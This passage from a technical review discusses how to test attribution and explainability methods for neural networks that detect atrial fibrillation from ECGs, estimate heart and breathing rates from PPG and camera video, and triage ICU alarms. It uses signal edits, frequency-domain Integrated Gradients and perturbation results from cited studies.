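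The new intervals average 0.845 s, which lowers the heart rate from 75 to 71 beats per minute. *Accurate detection of atrial fibrillation events with R-R intervals from ECG signals* reports that RR intervals in AF are shorter on average as well as more variable, so a network might respond to heart rate. The analyst should therefore compare the uneven copy with another copy that has even intervals of 0.845 s, because the two have the same average rate and similar traces of editing.

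To test the P waves, the analyst starts again from the original recording and replaces each P wave with a straight line from its start to its end. As a control, the analyst can straighten an equally long piece of the flat stretch before each P wave. The analyst also makes a copy with both uneven intervals and flattened P waves.

| Uneven intervals only | Flattened P waves only | Both edits | Likely explanation |
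|---|---|---|---|
| AF output rises | Little change | Rises about as much as with uneven intervals | The network uses timing |
| Little change | AF output rises | Rises about as much as with flattened P waves | The network uses the P wave |
| AF output rises | AF output rises | Rises further | The network uses both signs, and either one raises the output |
| Little change | Little change | AF output rises | The network needs both signs together |
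| Little change | Little change | Little change | The network uses something else, such as f waves or R-peak height, or the edits do not resemble AF closely enough |

If neither edit has an effect, the analyst can vary the height of the R-peaks from beat to beat without changing their timing. A rise in the output would suggest that it depends on this variation in height.

Comparing logits is better than comparing probabilities, because a rise in probability from 0.0005 to 0.005 looks negligible but multiplies the odds of AF by about ten. Editing the signal in small steps is also more informative than making one large edit. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes this approach for features such as a gradually lengthening PR interval. For rhythm, the analyst could gradually raise the coefficient of variation from zero to 23%, the value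 for the four intervals above, and record where the output starts to change.

### Keeping the edited ECG realistic

The output may also rise because the edited signal resembles no real ECG. Shortening an interval is riskier than lengthening it, because it can push the P wave into the preceding T wave. Suppose the T wave ends 0.34 s after the R-peak and the next P wave starts 0.20 s before the next R-peak. The level stretch between the two waves lasts 0.26 s in an interval of 0.80 s and 0.08 s in an interval of 0.62 s. In any interval under 0.54 s, the waves overlap.

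The intervals should not repeat in a fixed order either. A ten-second recording contains about 12 beats, so using the same four intervals three times would create a pattern. *Visualizing and Quantifying Irregular Heart Rate Irregularities to Identify Atrial Fibrillation Events* (Keidar, Elul and colleagues, 2021) characterises AF by its "irregular irregularity", which a repeating pattern lacks. In a real heart, the QT interval also adapts to the RR interval, so beats with an unchanging shape are slightly artificial.

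Some patients do have uneven intervals with normal P waves, for example those with frequent premature atrial beats. *AF-DETR* notes that frequent premature beats cause false alarms in rhythm-based methods, and that RR intervals in AF are sometimes regular. A rise after the interval edit may therefore reveal a real weakness in the network. Flattening the P waves imitates AF less closely, because it leaves a flat line where a patient with AF would usually have f waves. Adding f waves from a real AF recording would show whether the network needs them to detect AF.

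An unconstrained search for a counterfactual can change several features at once. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), the counterfactual raised the probability of AF from 0.0005 to 0.7712, but it also increased variability from peak to peak in a way that the paper does not attribute directly to AF. Such an example does not show which alteration changed the output.

### Inputs that contain only shape or only timing

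The Utrecht networks received only median beats, which contain no RR intervals. They could not measure irregularity, so their AF output must depend on the beat's shape, and a coloured R-peak in one of their heatmaps cannot represent uneven timing. The shape can still contain traces of heart rate, because the QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up.

The network in *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* receives only a histogram of RR intervals, so it cannot use P waves or the order of the intervals. According to the paper, a pacemaker can regulate the intervals and so alter the irregularity the network depends on.

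*Compressed Deep Learning Models for Wearable Atrial Fibrillation Detection through Attention* keeps the order of the intervals by giving its network 30 successive RR intervals, and also tests it on intervals between PPG pulses. An attribution for this network would score the intervals themselves, which avoids the ambiguity of a highlighted R-peak. For a network that takes the whole PPG waveform, the interval edit still works, but there is no P wave to flatten. The edit is also less realistic on a PPG because the heart has less time to fill during a short interval, so the next pulse is usually smaller.

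Another solution is to make timing visible in the input. Krasteva, Stoyanov and colleagues turned 30 seconds of ECG into an image in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Images* (2025). Each column of the image is one heartbeat, and colour represents voltage. A column covers 0.75 s on either side of the QRS complex. If the next R-peak falls within that window, its distance from the centre equals the RR interval. These neighbouring peaks form a smooth line across the image when the rhythm is even and a ragged line in AF. A heatmap can therefore mark the ragged line separately from the central row of R-peaks. However, intervals longer than 0.75 s fall outside the window, so only two of the four edited intervals above, 0.62 and 0.71 s, would fit.

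### Separate networks for beats and rhythm

In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) tried to separate shape from timing through network design. They trained two convolutional networks on the same ten-second lead II recordings. Each position in the last convolutional layer draws on 0.6 seconds of signal in the short-term network and 10 seconds in the long-term network.

On 986 unseen recordings, about half of them AF, the short-term network had an F1 score of 94.2%, the long-term network 95.1%, and a weighted average of their outputs 95.4%. F1 combines the share of AF cases detected with the share of AF detections that are correct.

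The researchers compared 13 attribution methods by altering the highest-scored samples first, either replacing them with values interpolated from the remaining samples or setting them to zero. The table gives the area under the network's error curve, so a higher number means the error grew faster.

| Order of alteration | Short-term, interpolated | Long-term, interpolated | Short-term, zeros | Long-term, zeros |
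|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.261 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.297 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Random | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that traces only evidence in favour of the output, had the best average with interpolation. With zeros, it did no better than random order, and Gradient × Input came first. Goettling and colleagues trust interpolation more because interpolating random samples barely affected the networks until about 70% had changed, while replacing samples with zeros harmed the networks' performance immediately. They had also scaled each recording to run from 0 to 1, so zero represented the lowest voltage in the recording.

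Each test also favours certain methods. Gradient × Input estimates the effect of setting a sample to zero, which is what the second test does. Interpolation without added noise favours maps whose high scores form long, unbroken stretches. That may be why Grad-CAM+, a variant of Grad-CAM, came second for the short-term network, although Grad-CAM came last in Utrecht.

The deep Taylor maps of the short-term network marked P waves in recordings without AF, and mainly the stretches before the QRS complex and after the T wave in recordings with AF. The maps of the long-term network marked QRS complexes. Goettling and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the long-term network uses rhythm, but it could also be using the height and shape of the QRS complexes, which its ten-second window contains.

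### Training a network on rhythm first

Hammer, Zannini and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning to Focus Self-Learning AI on Rhythm Improves Interpretability*, acknowledge that the shape of the QRS complex might determine the long-term network's output. They first trained it to find R-peaks, then kept the weights of up to eight of its nine convolutional layers fixed while training the rest to detect AF. The F1 score fell from 93.3% with no fixed layers to 87.6% with eight. The attribution concentrated more on the R-peaks as they fixed more layers, up to seven. But a network finds R-peaks by their shape, so this concentration does not show that it detects AF from timing.

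The follow-up, *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* (Zannini, Hammer and colleagues, 2026), used a better preparatory task. It trained the long-term network to predict the standard deviation of the RR intervals before training it on AF. It then tested whether the network's certainty on correctly classified recordings depended on variation in the RR intervals or in the height of the R-peaks. Interval variation significantly predicted certainty in all eight versions of the network, including the original, while height variation did so in only three.

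The version with eight fixed layers misclassified 18.2% of the recordings without AF. The coefficient of variation of the RR intervals averaged 51% in these recordings, compared with 23% in those it classified correctly. This is stronger evidence of reliance on timing than a heatmap, because it relates the output to the intervals themselves. The comparison is still observational, and recordings with uneven intervals may also contain beats with unusual shapes. Comparing each recording with a copy in which only the intervals were edited would remove that difference in beat shape.

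The same study also suggests that a short window may not fully exclude rhythm. When Zannini and colleagues trained the short-term network to predict the standard deviation of the RR intervals, its average error was 42 ms, compared with 23 ms for the long-term network. They do not report the error from always guessing the average, so it is unclear how much the short-term network learned. It could have learned something about rhythm because a 0.6-second window can contain two R-peaks when the heart beats faster than 100 times a minute.

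### Blanking parts of the beat

*A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* tests an AF detector by blanking the same part of every beat in all 12 leads. Blanking the P-wave region lowered the AUROC by 0.268 and the sensitivity, the share of AF cases detected, by 0.674. Blanking the same total duration at random positions lowered them by 0.014 and 0.110.

The region clearly matters, but the fall in sensitivity is surprising if the network relies on missing P waves. An AF recording has no P waves to remove, so blanking the region should not stop the network from detecting AF. The network may have relied on the f waves there, or the consistent gap before each QRS complex may have made the signal look more orderly. The random control does not rule out the second explanation, because its gaps have no fixed position in the beat.

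Blanking the QRS complexes lowered the AUROC by 0.250 and the sensitivity by 0.808. The paper attributes this to the loss of RR irregularity, but blanking also removes the height and shape of the QRS complexes. It may not remove the irregularity, because the remaining T waves are also unevenly spaced.

### A reference input that moves with the recording

Methods that multiply by the voltage can hardly mark a missing P wave, because the voltage there is close to zero. Using a reference input with a normal P wave solves this, because the difference between the two signals contains the missing wave. The two signals must be aligned, which is why Getnet and colleagues made their resting reference shift-invariant.

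Their program finds the best match by multiplying the two signals sample by sample at each shift, adding up the products and keeping the shift with the largest absolute total. If the recording starts 100 ms later, the best-matching reference shifts by the same amount. The same waves therefore keep their scores, provided the network's output does not depend on where the recording starts.

Shifting a whole recording leaves every RR interval unchanged, so invariance to such shifts cannot show whether a network uses timing. A single shift also cannot correct for uneven intervals or a different heart rate. If the first R-peak of the edited recording lines up with that of a reference with even intervals of 0.80 s, the next four are 180 ms early, 30 ms early, 120 ms early and 180 ms late, so the resulting scores mix differences in timing with differences in height.

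Getnet and colleagues also divide the average RR interval into four equal parts and add up the scores in each. With an average of 0.845 s, each part lasts 211 ms, so the four parts would miss the last 255 ms of a 1.10 s interval, where a P wave would normally be. Aligning the reference separately with each beat would make the P-wave regions comparable but would also remove the differences in RR intervals from the comparison.

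## Checking heart-rate and breathing-rate models by frequency

A network that estimates heart rate from a PPG may use every pulse about equally, because a rate depends on how often something repeats over the whole recording. A heatmap over time will then highlight them all, but it will not show whether the estimate is based on pulses or arm swings, since both continue throughout the recording.

### Pulse and motion in the same sample

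Each PPG sample is a single brightness value, the sum of contributions from the pulse, breathing and movement. Kechris and colleagues contrast this with a photograph, where a nearer object hides the one behind it, so each pixel carries information about only one object.

Suppose a PPG contains only a pulse and some motion. At sample A the pulse contributes 0.5 and motion −0.4, and at sample B they contribute −0.3 and −0.4. The network's output has an average slope of 2 at A and −2 at B. With a flat reference input, Integrated Gradients multiplies each value by its slope:

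| | Sample A | Sample B | Score by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Motion | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score by sample | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is the ordinary heatmap, in which B appears seven times as important as A. The right-hand column shows that the pulse accounts for the whole output and that the effects of motion cancel out. Both come from the same calculation, but only the column is useful for checking whether the network used the pulse.

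### Integrated Gradients by frequency

In a real recording, nobody knows how much of each sample comes from the pulse. But the pulse and motion often have different frequencies, so separating the recording by frequency can partly separate them. The Fourier transform separates it by writing the recording as a sum of smooth oscillations, called components, each with a fixed frequency. Two numbers describe component k, the size pₖ of its cosine part and the size qₖ of its sine part.

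Kechris and colleagues score each component instead of each sample:

scoreₖ = (pₖ − p′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pₖ dα + (qₖ − q′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂qₖ dα

The integrals average the slopes along the same straight path as in the ordinary method. The unchanged network still receives time samples. At each step along the path, the program converts the components back into a signal, runs the network and computes how steeply the output changes with each component. The scores again add up to F(x) − F(x′).

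The link with the table becomes clear if cₖ(i) stands for what component k contributes to sample i, and gᵢ for the averaged slope at that sample. With a flat reference input,

scoreₖ = Σᵢ cₖ(i) × gᵢ

This is the sum along one row of the table. A frequency map therefore uses the same slopes as a time map but groups them differently. It also shares a weakness with the time map, because strong frequency components tend to get high scores, just as tall ECG waves do in a time map.

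### A network built from two filters

To test the method on a network whose workings they knew, Kechris and colleagues built one by hand. Its inputs were pure oscillations from two classes, one centred on 1 Hz and the other on 4 Hz. One filter passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passed those above. A ReLU then removed the negative half of each filtered signal, and the network averaged what was left. For an oscillation of height a and a filter that multiplies that frequency by b, the output is

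F(x) = ab/π

An oscillation of height 1 that passes through unchanged gives about 0.32, and one that the filter blocks gives about zero.

The time map for this network highlighted samples at regular intervals, which did little to explain how the network told the classes apart. The frequency map assigned the whole score to the 1 Hz component for one class and to the 4 Hz component for the other. When the researchers varied the input frequency, the scores followed how strongly each filter passed each frequency.

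This confirms that the formula works, but the test is easy because a pure 1 Hz oscillation has no other components. Every other frequency must score zero, so by completeness, 1 Hz must receive the entire output. An input that mixed 1 Hz and 4 Hz would be a harder test. The method should pass it too, because a component that the filter blocks cannot affect the output, so its slope is zero.

### Heart rate from a wrist sensor

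The researchers then explained KID-PPG, a convolutional network that estimates heart rate from a wrist PPG. Over a short window, a clean PPG consists mainly of a component at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that rate, because the pulse is not a pure sine wave. The attribution of a network that works properly should therefore fall mainly at these two frequencies.

In one recording, the estimate was wrong by 0.93 beats per minute, and the attribution fell mostly on the heart rate, with less on twice that frequency. In another, the estimate was wrong by 26.78 beats per minute, and the attribution fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. A doctor who saw only the second estimate would have no reason to doubt it, but the frequency map shows that it came from interference.

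Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but the researchers also ran a perturbation test on recordings from 15 people. They deleted the highest-scored components or samples, or kept only those. The table gives the average change in the estimate, in beats per minute.

| Alteration | 3.125% of features | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top frequencies | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
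| Delete the top time samples | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Delete random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Keep only the top frequencies | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Keep only the top time samples | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Keep only random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

Deleting about 3% of the frequencies changed the estimate more than six times as much as deleting 3% of the samples. Much of that difference probably comes from the signal rather than the quality of the maps. A steady pulse is spread over every sample but concentrated in a few frequencies, so deleting 3% of the frequencies can remove the whole pulse, while deleting 3% of the samples only leaves small gaps in it.

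Random frequencies are a fairer comparison, and the frequency map clearly beat them, 66.39 to 8.53. But most frequencies in a PPG contain very little signal, so deleting random ones usually removes nothing important. A harder control would delete the strongest frequencies, which anyone can find without the network. If that changed the estimate just as much, the test would show only that the network responds to strong frequencies.

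The flat reference input causes another difficulty because it has no heart rate, and a network trained only on real pulses may output any number for it. If the network outputs 80 for the flat line and 72 for the recording, the scores add up to −8. The component at the heart rate may then have a negative score even though the network used it correctly, and a map that keeps only positive scores would omit it. Analysts should report the network's output for the flat line, or replace the flat line with a copy of the recording that has one component filtered out.

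### What a frequency map can hide

Kechris and colleagues warn that if analysts choose the wrong domain, or base their choice on a mistaken belief about the signal, the method will produce clean-looking maps that may mislead. They also caution that a map is not definitive proof of how a model behaves. Their frequency version scored best on only one of five benchmark datasets of other kinds of signal, so frequency is not always the best choice.

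The frequency domain works well for heart rate as long as the rate is steady and motion has a different frequency. *FreqPhys* (2026), which presents a network for measuring the pulse by camera, explains that a filter can remove noise outside the range of possible heart rates, but motion also adds noise inside that range, which blurs the peak at the heart rate.

Suppose someone with a heart rate of 72 beats per minute, or 1.2 Hz, walks at 144 steps per minute, or 2.4 Hz. Attribution at 2.4 Hz may then mean that the network used the second harmonic of the heart rate or the steps. If the device also has an accelerometer, the analyst can look for the step rate in its signal and repeat the check on recordings in which the step rate isn't twice the heart rate. A frequency map also doesn't show when something happened. A heart rate that rises from 70 to 90 beats per minute during the recording spreads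 over many frequencies, and so does a single jolt of the wrist.

### The right place but the wrong rate

A camera can also measure the pulse, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. The attribution can then be a map of the face, and researchers have often taken highlighted areas of skin on this map as a sign that the network measures the pulse. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, tested whether such maps indicate how accurate the pulse estimate is.

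The researchers filmed people in eight conditions: sitting still under three levels of light, cycling under the same three levels, speaking, and turning their heads. They trained a separate network for each condition and tested it on 12 people it had not been trained on. Each network estimated one heart rate for every 5.12 seconds of video. The researchers used four attribution methods to produce the maps. Skin coverage was the share of attribution on the skin of the face and nose.

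They also measured faithfulness with a perturbation score called SaCo. A program sorts the image regions by score into eight groups, hides each group in turn and measures how much the predicted pulse waveform changes. SaCo is 1 if hiding a higher-scored group always changes the waveform at least as much as hiding a lower-scored one, and −1 if the order is reversed.

The table gives results for Beyond Intuition, the method with the highest coverage in most conditions. It combines the network's attention weights with gradients.

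| Condition | Average error (beats per minute) | Median skin coverage | Median SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still, 200 lux | 1.96 | 0.789 | 0.837 |
| Sitting still, 40 lux | 6.2 | 0.180 | −0.178 |
| Speaking, 200 lux | 8.9 | 0.632 | 0.863 |
| Turning the head, 200 lux | 12.9 | 0.620 | 0.751 |
| Cycling, 200 lux | 16.1 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Cycling, 40 lux | 18.6 | 0.369 | 0.201 |

Attribution on the skin did not guarantee a good estimate. During cycling at 200 lux, most of the attribution was on the skin and the maps ranked the regions well, but the average error was more than eight times as large as for people sitting still. In dim light, hardly any attribution fell on the skin of people sitting still, yet the error was smaller than for people speaking in better light.

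Comparisons within each person gave the same result. Chen and Nordling calculated 252 correlations among coverage, SaCo and three measures of performance, and included an older public dataset as a ninth condition. Of these, 186 were weaker than 0.10, and 28 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. When they pooled the clips from different people, 146 appeared significant. Those correlations mostly reflected differences between people, such as skin tone and face shape, and did not help identify which of a person's clips had a bad estimate.

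A map can have a high SaCo even when the model's error is large, because a faithful map shows what the network used, and the network may have used skin whose colour changed because of movement. The pulse appears in the skin, but shadows and head movements also change the skin's brightness, so a pixel on the cheek mixes sources just as a PPG sample does. Combining a map of the face with a frequency map would show whether the network used changes at the heart rate or at the cycling rate.

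### How breathing changes the PPG and the ECG

Breathing rate is harder to check, because breathing affects the PPG in several ways and not all of these effects appear at the breathing rate. Harris and colleagues call breathing rate one of the most sensitive signs that a patient is deteriorating. In *Determining respiratory rate from photoplethysmogram and electrocardiogram signals using respiratory quality indices*, Baker, Xiang and Atkinson (2021) note that hospital staff often still count breaths by hand.

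Breathing affects a PPG by changing the pressure in the chest, which the PPG records only indirectly (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Photoplethysmogram-Based Deep Learning Model for Continuous Respiratory Rate Estimation*). Davies and Mandic (2022) explain in *Rapid Extraction of Respiratory Waveforms from Photoplethysmography* that when a person breathes out, the pressure in the chest rises, so less blood returns from the veins to the heart and more stays at the sensor. This shifts the level of the whole signal. Blood also moves from the lungs into the left side of the heart, which then pumps more with each beat, making the pulses taller. The heart slows slightly, so the pulses are further apart. These changes reverse when the person breathes in.

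Breathing has similar effects on the ECG, with partly different causes. The RR intervals lengthen and shorten with breathing, as the intervals between pulses do. The R-peaks also change in height, mainly because the chest moves the electrodes relative to the heart. These movements can also make the level of the trace drift.

### Why breathing appears next to the heart rate

A change in the level of the signal 15 times a minute produces a component at 0.25 Hz, where one would expect to find breathing. A change in the height of the pulses does not. Take a pulse of 1.2 Hz whose height rises and falls by 20% at 0.25 Hz:

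f(t) = [1 + 0.2 cos(2π × 0.25t)] × cos(2π × 1.2t)

Multiplying out gives the plain pulse plus a product of two cosines. The identity cos A cos B = ½cos(A − B) + ½cos(A + B) turns that product into a sum:

f(t) = cos(2π × 1.2t) + 0.1 cos(2π × 0.95t) + 0.1 cos(2π × 1.45t)

The signal has components at the heart rate of 1.2 Hz, at 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 Hz and at 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.45 Hz, but none at the breathing rate of 0.25 Hz. A frequency map for a correct breathing-rate model may therefore show attribution around the heart rate and none at the breathing rate. An analyst who expected attribution only at 0.25 Hz would wrongly reject the model.

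The same calculation shows that a filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz removes the shift in level but leaves all three components of f(t), so the network can still recover the breathing rate from the height of the pulses. *Explainable CNN–BiLSTM Framework for Multi-Class Sleep Apnea Severity Detection* (Al-Quran, Jawarneh and colleagues, 2026) filters its ECGs at 0.5 Hz and then measures RR intervals and the variability of R-peak height, both of which can still reflect breathing.

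Changes in timing add components at the same two side frequencies. If the heart rate varies by 1.5 beats per minute (0.025 Hz) on either side of its average and is slowest when the pulses are tallest, the pulse without its changes in height is approximately

cos(2π × 1.2t) + 0.05 cos(2π × 0.95t) − 0.05 cos(2π × 1.45t)

When both effects are present, the component at 0.95 Hz grows to about 0.15 and the one at 1.45 Hz shrinks to about 0.05. *Data-Driven Time-Frequency Tessellation for Signals with Oscillatory Amplitude Envelopes and Instantaneous Frequency* (Laine and Wu, 2026) derives this interaction in a more general form and shows a real PPG in which the lower side frequency is stronger. The balance can differ between patients, for example if there is a delay between the changes in height and in timing. Unequal attribution on the two sides is therefore not a sign of a fault.

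Attribution at 1.2 Hz itself can also be legitimate, because a network may need the component at the heart rate to calculate the breathing rate correctly from the components beside it. Suppose a network follows the height of the pulses and counts how often it peaks. Deleting the 1.2 Hz component leaves 0.2 cos(2π × 0.25t) × cos(2π × 1.2t), whose height peaks twice in every breath, so the network would output 30 breaths a minute instead of 15.

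Real signals contain more frequencies than the pulse and breathing rates. *How nonlinear-type time-frequency analysis can help in sensing instantaneous heart rate* (Cicone and Wu, 2017) gives an example of a PPG with a pulse of 1.2 Hz that also has peaks at 2.4 Hz, 3.6 Hz and higher multiples. Each multiple can have side frequencies, such as 2.15 and 2.65 Hz around 2.4 Hz. Breathing is not a smooth oscillation, and in another of their recordings a breathing rate of about 0.3 Hz also produced a component at 0.6 Hz. Attribution at 0.6 Hz could therefore mean a breathing rate of 36 breaths a minute or twice a rate of 18.

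A reference mask for breathing would have to include the breathing rate, the heart rate, the side frequencies and several multiples. That would cover much of the range below 3 Hz, so a map unrelated to breathing could easily score well on it. Agreement with the mask is therefore weak evidence unless the analyst also alters the breathing in the signal and checks how the output changes.

### How long the window must be

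A Fourier transform of a window lasting T seconds has components 1/T Hz apart. In practice, two frequencies in the signal need to be somewhat further apart than that to appear as separate peaks.

| Window | Spacing | Spacing in cycles per minute | Breaths in the window at 15 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 s | 0.195 Hz | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| 9.6 s | 0.104 Hz | 6.25 | 2.4 |
| 28 s | 0.036 Hz | 2.1 | 7 |
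| 60 s | 0.017 Hz | 1 | 15 |

With a 5.12-second window, as in the camera study, a frequency map can hardly distinguish a heart rate of 72 beats per minute from arm movements at 78 per minute. Adding zeros to the end of the window gives more closely spaced points and a smoother curve, but as Chen and Nordling point out, it does not improve the resolution.

The spacing limits how well a map can separate nearby frequencies more than it limits the accuracy of a rate estimate, because a single clear peak can be located much more precisely than the spacing. Chen and Nordling estimated heart rate from the finger PPG in two ways, using its strongest frequency and the time between pulses. In people who were not cycling, the two estimates typically differed by about one beat per minute, despite the spacing of 11.7 beats per minute.

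Separating a side frequency from the heart rate requires a longer window. Laine and Wu found that a 10-second window blurred them together in a PPG, while a 28-second window separated them. Slow breathing makes them harder to separate, because at six breaths a minute the side frequencies are only 0.1 Hz from the heart rate. *Respiratory Monitoring in Motion*, an overview of wearable sensors, lists a PPG method that uses windows of 50 to 100 seconds.

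Longer windows have a drawback, because rates can change within them. In the camera study's cycling recordings, heart rate changed by more than 10 beats per minute between successive 5.12-second clips about a fifth of the time. A one-minute window would spread a heart rate that changes this quickly over many frequencies and hide the side frequencies again.

Slow changes in blood pressure cause a similar problem. Davies and Mandic note that one widely used set of hospital recordings has strong blood pressure variations at about 0.12 Hz, or seven a minute, which are difficult to distinguish from breathing. Their network receives 9.6 seconds of signal at a time, little more than one cycle of this variation. Attribution at the lowest frequencies could therefore reflect either blood pressure or breathing.

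Sleep studies need even more time. Al-Quran and colleagues analyse ECG in 60-second segments to match labels that mark sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing) minute by minute. Some of their features measure variation in the RR intervals between 0.003 and 0.04 Hz, and at 0.003 Hz a single cycle lasts more than five minutes. The researchers acknowledge that guidelines recommend at least five minutes of ECG and advise caution with these features. A high attribution score for one of them is weak evidence about slow variation in heart rhythm, because the segment is too short to measure it.

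### What a ventilator changes

Pressure in the chest falls when a person breathes in unaided but rises when a ventilator pushes air into the lungs. This tends to reverse the changes in signal level and pulse height, although the effect on pulse height also depends on how long blood takes to pass through the lungs. Sedation often weakens the changes in timing.

When the reversal makes pulses taller as air enters the lungs instead of as it leaves, the components in the example stay at 0.95, 1.2 and 1.45 Hz, and the side components change sign. Their balance may also change. If the heart still speeds up as air enters, the upper side component becomes stronger than the lower one. A check can therefore use the same mask for ventilated patients only if it does not expect a particular balance between the side components.

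A model that reconstructs the breathing waveform can be wrong in more ways than one that outputs only a rate. If it learned from people breathing unaided, it might confuse breathing in with breathing out in a ventilated patient and still get the rate right. Davies and Mandic trained their network on 42 people, some breathing spontaneously and others with controlled breathing, so results for the whole group don't show whether the network works equally well for both.

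Ventilators also make breathing unusually regular. If most patients in the training data were on machines set to 15 breaths a minute, a network could achieve a low average error by always outputting about 15. Its attribution might still fall near the heart rate, as physiology predicts. Testing the network on patients with other ventilator settings would reveal the problem.

### Few explanations of breathing models

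Breathing rate is the most studied respiratory task for networks that take PPG as input, according to *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data*. But few published studies compute attributions for these networks, and none appears to test frequency attributions for a breathing model as the wrist heart-rate study did for heart rate. There is similarly little evidence on sleep apnoea.

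Davies and Mandic made an early attempt to interpret their network by inspecting its filters. For each input, they traced the largest value in the network's compressed representation back to one of eight filters in the first layer. One filter was most important for slow breathing, with a median of 10 breaths a minute, and another for faster breathing, with a median of 18. The first filter's weights followed a slower pattern than the second's. Davies and Mandic conclude that the network partly sorts its inputs by frequency.

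However, their plots could hardly have shown the side frequencies. They smoothed the weights with a one-second moving average before plotting them, which preserves 90% of a 0.25 Hz pattern but only 5% of one at 0.95 Hz and 22% of one at 1.45 Hz. The filters may therefore also have responded to frequencies near the heart rate. Age is another possible explanation. Of the 42 people, 29 were children, who tend to have faster breathing and heart rates than adults, so a network could have estimated breathing rate partly from heart rate.

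Al-Quran and colleagues used SHAP to explain a network that grades the severity of sleep apnoea. The network receives 45 features calculated from the ECG, not the signal itself. The highest-ranked features were RMSSD, which measures how much successive RR intervals differ, and pNN50, the share of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 ms. This ranking is plausible, because pauses in breathing disturb the heart's rhythm. But age and irregular heartbeats also affect both features, and the SHAP scores cannot show what caused the variation.

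The closest quantified check concerns brain waves. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) measured the correlation between a sleep-stage model's attributions and the strength of the frequencies known to mark each stage, in groups of people with different severities of sleep apnoea. Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation on average and Grad-CAM the lowest, close to zero. Even for Integrated Gradients the correlation was modest, at 0.27 in one example of light sleep. The same approach could work for breathing if researchers compared attributions with a separately measured breathing signal.

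Until such studies exist, analysts can test a breathing model by editing the signal. They can take a PPG from someone who breathes 15 times a minute and rescale the pulses so that their height varies 20 times a minute, leaving the level and timing alone. If the output moves from 15 towards 20, the network uses pulse height. They can then do the same for the level and the timing. If none of these edits changes the output, they can raise the heart rate while keeping all three breathing effects at 15 a minute. If the output then changes, the network is probably estimating the breathing rate from the heart rate.

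## Checking explanations on intensive-care recordings

The editing tests described so far work best on a clean recording with every channel present. In intensive care, patients move and sensors come loose. Drugs, pacemakers and ventilators also change the signals, and a ventilator can reverse the effect of breathing on pulse height. An attribution may therefore highlight the patient's physiology, an artifact or an effect of treatment, and a heatmap does not distinguish between them.

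### Artefacts and missing channels

An artefact is a disturbance in the signal that the heart did not cause. Whether attribution should fall on an artefact depends on the network's task. A burst of motion should not affect a heart-rate estimate, but it should affect an assessment of signal quality.

A heatmap cannot locate every fault in a recording. Many intensive-care patients have an arterial line, a catheter in an artery connected to a pressure sensor that staff must keep level with the heart. A sensor 10 cm too low adds roughly 7.5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) to every sample, so no stretch of the recording looks faulty. The tubing can also distort the wave. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, note that critically ill patients very often have underdamped waveforms, which overstate the systolic pressure.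 A heatmap that marks the systolic peak would look plausible even if the tubing had produced part of the peak's height.

Recordings can lack channels listed in a dataset's documentation. *VTaC* is a public collection of more than 5,000 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles. According to its description, every recording has at least two ECG leads and one pulse waveform, either PPG or arterial pressure. But Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, found only one usable ECG lead in 45 of the 5,037 recordings and no usable pulse waveform in 304. In 12 of those 304, the file listed a pulse channel that contained no usable data.

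Networks usually receive zeros in place of a missing channel, plus a mask that indicates which channels are present. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zeros gives a missing channel a score of zero, because the channel equals its reference, however much its absence changed the output. To measure that effect, the analyst has to remove the channel from recordings that have it and run the network again.

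Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, removed or corrupted individual input channels of a network that separates true alarms from false ones. They scored the network out of 100, penalising a missed true alarm five times as heavily as a false one. Removing the PPG lowered the score by 4.85 points, and replacing it with random noise lowered it by 6.42. For arterial pressure, the falls were 1.33 and 4.98 points. In the single run they tested, a corrupted channel therefore did more harm than a missing one. Their preprocessing may contribute, because it rescales each channel to the same spread in every ten-second segment, which would enlarge the faint noise of a detached sensor to the size of a real pulse.

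The network's confidence may not reveal the problem either. Syed and Yasaei trained their model to output a separate reliability score, which responded to signal damage that barely changed the estimated probability of a true alarm.

An analyst can test whether an artefact is spoiling an attribution by repairing the affected part of the recording. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examined a network that measures the pulse from video of the face. In one clip, a hand disturbed six frames. After the researchers replaced those frames, the faithfulness score recovered to about 0.8 for all four attribution methods. A single clip is weak evidence, but the same test would work on a PPG with a short burst of motion.

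### Agreement with an expert's marks

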